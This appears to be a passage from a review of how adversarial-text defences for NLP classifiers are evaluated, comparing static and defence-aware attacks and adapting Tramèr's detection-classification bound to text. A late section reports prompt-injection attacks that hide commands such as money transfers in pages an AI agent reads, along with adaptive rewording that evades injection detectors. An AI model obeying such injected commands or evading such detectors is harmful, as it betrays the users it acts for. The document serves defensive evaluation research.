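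For TMD the evidence is indirect. Nguyen and Luu compared it with ASCC, a defence that retrains the classifier. Under PWWS on AG News, BERT retrained with ASCC scored 32.8%, below the undefended BERT's 39.2%. That result would be very odd if both models had been tested on texts written to fool the undefended one, so the attacks almost certainly targeted each system separately.

Confidence detectors have been tested against attackers with partial knowledge of the defence. A far-boundary attack uses knowledge of what these detectors measure but does not query them. On SST-2, it halved the share of attacks that MSP caught.

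A static search ends with the first text that fools the bare classifier, and whether that text also gets past the defence is a matter of luck. A search against the defended system carries on, so static tests should overstate robustness more when the attacker has more substitutes to try. Results for BERT under TextFooler fit this:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | 12 candidates | 50 candidates | Drop |
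|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, mask and refill | 81.5 | 51.0 | 30.5 |
| IMDB, GPT-3.5 | 79.3 | 73.5 | 5.8 |
| AG News, mask and refill | 61.5 | 34.9 | 26.6 |
| AG News, GPT-3.5 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 2.3 |

Moraffah and colleagues compare these accuracies directly and credit the difference to the large language model. But their attacker never queried the rewriter, so a longer list of substitutes helped it little. Their full prompt also contained the correct label, which would keep accuracy steady under almost any attack, and the table can't separate the two causes. With 12 candidates on IMDB, mask-and-refill scored slightly higher even though it faced the harder test and wasn't given the label.

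Researchers probably fall back on static tests partly because attacking a defended system takes so many model calls. TextFooler needs an average of 1,134 queries to attack an IMDB review. If MLMD checked each query, adding 645 classifications each time, attacking a single review would take over 700,000 classifications. Attacking the GPT-3.5 rewriter on 1,000 reviews would take more than a million calls to OpenAI. Li, Song and Qiu found attacks on their defended system so slow that they cut further experiments to 100 texts.

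### The same detectors under both kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues ran static and defence-aware tests on the same two detectors, FGWS and their own Randomized Substitution and Vote. The victim was a CNN trained on AG News that labelled 92.1% of clean texts correctly. Three of the five attacks (GA, PSO and HLA) improve a whole population of altered texts at once. HLA needs only the labels the system returns.

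| Accuracy (%) | GA | PWWS | PSO | TextFooler | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43.6 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 24.8 | 41.9 |
| FGWS, static | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| FGWS, defence-aware | 48.3 | 45.4 | 42.7 | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote, static | 84.1 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 88.1 |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote, defence-aware | 83.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 89.4 |

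(A second table in the paper gives 34.8% for the undefended CNN under TextFooler. The other four figures agree, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

FGWS averages 77.1% under static attacks but only 47.6% when the attacker can query it, losing roughly three quarters of its apparent gain over the undefended classifier. The two detectors would seem fairly close from the static results alone.

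Randomized Substitution and Vote loses only about one point on average, from 86.0% to 84.8%, and under HLA it does slightly better than in the static test. The HLA result is a little suspicious, because an attacker who can query the defence could always reuse the static texts. A competent defence-aware attack should therefore do at least as well as a static one, apart from chance. The HLA search apparently worked poorly against the defended system, and the other searches may have too.

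The test covers one dataset and an older type of classifier. Wang and colleagues left out a third detector, DISP, because attacking it would have taken too much computation.

### What randomness does to the search

FGWS always makes the same replacements for a given text, whereas Randomized Substitution and Vote draws new synonyms for every query. Wang and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty frustrates the attacks.

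Suppose one substitute word lowers the system's average confidence in the correct label by one percentage point more than another does, and each confidence reading varies at random with a standard deviation of five points. A single comparison then picks the better substitute only about 56% of the time. TextFooler makes many such comparisons for each text and treats each result as exact.

The noise does not change the system's average outputs, though. If the defended system usually mislabels some altered text, the attacker just needs more queries to find it. This kind of randomness delays the attack, and the length of the delay depends on how many queries the operator allows.

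A random defence can also look worse than it is. If it mislabels a text on 1% of runs, 300 queries on similar texts have a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong label. The attack program records a success, although the system would probably label the same text correctly on the next run. One wrong label may be enough for a spammer who can send a message many times, but it isn't enough for somebody who gets a single attempt.

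Most of the encouraging results against defence-aware attackers come from defences with a random step. Mask-and-refill and MaskPure choose their masks at random, TMD draws random vectors for its generator, and DiffuseDef adds noise. FGWS, which has no random step, did badly. These tests don't show how much of the gain comes from repairing the text and how much from disrupting the attacker's search.

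Some results hint that much of the protection comes from confusing the attacker's search. DiffuseDef did far worse under attacks that use gradients than under TextFooler. MaskPure gained 30 points on AG News by returning only the winner of the vote, and that gain came entirely from limiting what the attacker could observe.

Research on image defences met similar problems earlier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls defences that rely on randomness notoriously hard to evaluate, and leaves open whether randomness at run time can make a model more robust at all. Later tests also showed that early results for diffusion purification of images were too high, and stronger attacks completely broke many image detectors.

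### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's main result helps to explain that record. The proof shows that, if computing time doesn't matter, detectors can withstand attacks at most twice as large as those classifiers can withstand, even though a detector can raise an alarm without knowing the correct label.

Let *f* be a classifier with a detector attached, which returns either a label or an alarm, written ⊥. Let *d* measure the distance between two inputs. The system is robust on an input *x* with true label *y*, at distance ε, if

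*f*(*x*) = *y*, and *f*(*x\**) is *y* or ⊥ for every *x\** with *d*(*x*, *x\**) ≤ ε.

The first condition rules out a detector that simply flags everything. From *f*, Tramèr builds a classifier *g* that never raises an alarm:

1. If *f* gives *x\** a label, return that label.
2. If *f* flags *x\**, search the inputs within ε/2 of *x\** for one that *f* does not flag, and return its label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

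Suppose the attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2. If *f* gives *x\** a label, the label is correct, because *x\** is within ε of *x*. If *f* flags *x\**, the search can't come up empty, because the original *x* is itself within ε/2 of *x\** and *f* labels it. The search may find some other input *x*′ first. But the triangle inequality gives

*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x\**) + *d*(*x\**, *x*′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

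so *x*′ is also within the range where *f* never gives a wrong label. Either way *g* returns *y*. A detector that is robust at distance ε thus yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle: a code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

For images, the search in the second step means solving an optimisation problem that has no efficient general method, so *g* is not a practical classifier. But *g* needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to hold robust classifiers back more than a lack of computing power. If so, a claim of robust detection should be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at half the distance.

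Tramèr used this to check 14 published image detectors. If a detector has a false positive rate *F*, misses a share *M* of attacks, and sits on a classifier with error rate *E* on clean inputs, its robust accuracy is at least

1 − (*F* + *M* + *E*).

One detector for small colour photographs had *F* = 20%, *M* = 19% and *E* = 5%, which implies a classifier that reaches at least 56% at half the distance. The best known classifier reached 10% at that distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best known, but none of their papers claimed to have built such a classifier. One of the twelve was the density detector of Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, whose implied classifier was only slightly better, at 43% against 36%.

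It is more likely that these researchers' attacks were too weak than that they had made a breakthrough without noticing. Most had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks. When robustness is mathematically proven, detection and classification give similar results. A certified detector reached 37%, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half the distance.

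### Counting distance in words

The argument uses nothing specific to images, so it holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two texts. A detector robust to any two word changes yields a classifier robust to any one. A detector robust to three still guarantees a classifier robust to only one, because changes come in whole numbers.

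With a fixed list of substitutes, the search is at least finite. A 40-word news item with 50 possible substitutes for each word has 1 + 40 × 50 = 2,001 versions with at most one word replaced, and RTD-Guard, at 14 milliseconds each, could check them all in about 28 seconds. Allowing up to six replacements raises the number to about 6 × 10¹⁶, so the construction soon becomes as impractical as it is for images.

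Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector flags any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The proof needs a point halfway between the original and the altered input. When the attack makes an even number of word changes, applying half of them gives such a point. But the halfway text may be ungrammatical, and a classifier that is robust only on grammatical texts might misclassify it.

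The argument is harder to transfer to real attacks on text, because they don't allow every change of a given size. One problem is that a synonym of a synonym may not be a synonym of the original word. "Tough" can replace "hard", and "resilient" can replace "tough", but "resilient" is a poor substitute for "hard". The search in the second step might land on "resilient", while the detector's tests covered only direct synonyms of "hard". Repairing the argument would require counting swaps along the chain and testing the detector on texts two swaps away in the same position.

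Limits on similarity are easier to handle. Nguyen and Luu required the embeddings of the original and altered texts to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.84, or an angle of at most about 33 degrees. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the classifier's limit is half that angle, which is a similarity of about 0.96.

The more basic problem is that an attacker's edits can change a text's meaning. In SNLI, replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the correct label. If both versions are ordinary inputs, no detector can be robust to every one-word change, because it must label the two versions differently. Tramèr found a similar case among the image detectors, where the permitted change was larger than the average distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Counting changed words is therefore too crude a way to limit attacks on short texts.

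The same check works on a text detector, with those reservations. On AG News, RTD-Guard misses 2.5% of TextFooler's examples at a 10% false positive rate, and BERT mislabels about 6% of clean items. The formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 81%. TextFooler changed nine and 11 words in two of the earlier news items, so half the distance would be four or five words. If the 81% held against every attack of that size, a classifier would exist that gets 81% of news items right whichever four or five words an attacker swaps.

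RanMASK's certificate covers about that many changes for just over half of the items. The comparison is loose, because a certificate is a guaranteed minimum and RanMASK's holds for any replacement words, even absurd ones. Still, 81% would be remarkable, and a static test is weak evidence for it.

### Detectors of malicious instructions

Some of the newest evidence concerns AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser on a person's behalf. An attacker can hide a command, such as one to send money to a certain account, in a page the agent will read, and a detector has to find it. This resembles adversarial text because the attacker can reword the command until the detector misses it but the agent can still follow it.

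In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested their own detector, CAD, and ten other defences. CAD classifies each sentence from its embedding and from how the sentence changes the embedding of the user's request and the whole document. They used a static attack, which has fixed wording, and an adaptive attack, which optimises its wording against the agent with its defence in place. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and was tested on two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

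| Attacks that succeeded (%) | AgentDojo, static | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, static | AgentDyn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| PromptLocate | 43.8 | 21.0 | 47.2 | 33.6 |
| DataFilter | 12.8 | 33.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| CAD | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

PIGuard and CAD both scored perfectly on the static AgentDojo test, but under the adaptive attack PIGuard let through more than a quarter of the commands and CAD about one in twelve. In ordinary use, the agent completed 57.6% of AgentDojo tasks with CAD and 65.8% without it. Adversarial training reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on AgentDojo to zero with a modest further drop in task completion, but on one group of AgentDyn tasks it greatly reduced completion while providing little extra protection.

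The adaptive attack is not the worst case. It was less successful than the fixed wording against the undefended agent and PromptLocate, and a real attacker would use whichever works better. PromptLocate's figure on AgentDojo should therefore be at least 43.8%, and CAD's 8.0% is also a minimum.

### What a sound evaluation reports

A report on a defence should state which system the attacker queried, what that system returned, the query limit, and how many queries the attacker used. If the defence returns votes or bare labels, the report should also give results for averaged probabilities. If the defence has a random step, the experimenter should run each finished adversarial text through it many times and report how often the label is wrong.

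Evaluations should combine results from several attacks text by text, because an attacker can try all five attacks on the same text. The lowest defence-aware accuracy for Randomized Substitution and Vote under a single attack is 81.4%, for PWWS. Combined accuracy would be about 81% if all the attacks succeed on the same texts and about 59% if each succeeds on different ones, and the published table is compatible with both. The combined count should also include the static texts.

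An evaluation should fix the detector's threshold before the attack begins and report the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's clean error together. Tramèr could not derive a useful bound from an AUC alone, and AUC is the main metric reported for many of the text detectors above.

People should also label the texts that get through. A search against a defended system tends to change more words, as in the film review that ended up with "oils can not last endless", so the texts that succeed are more likely to have lost their original meaning. Counting texts that have lost their meaning as failures of the defence would make it look weaker than it is.
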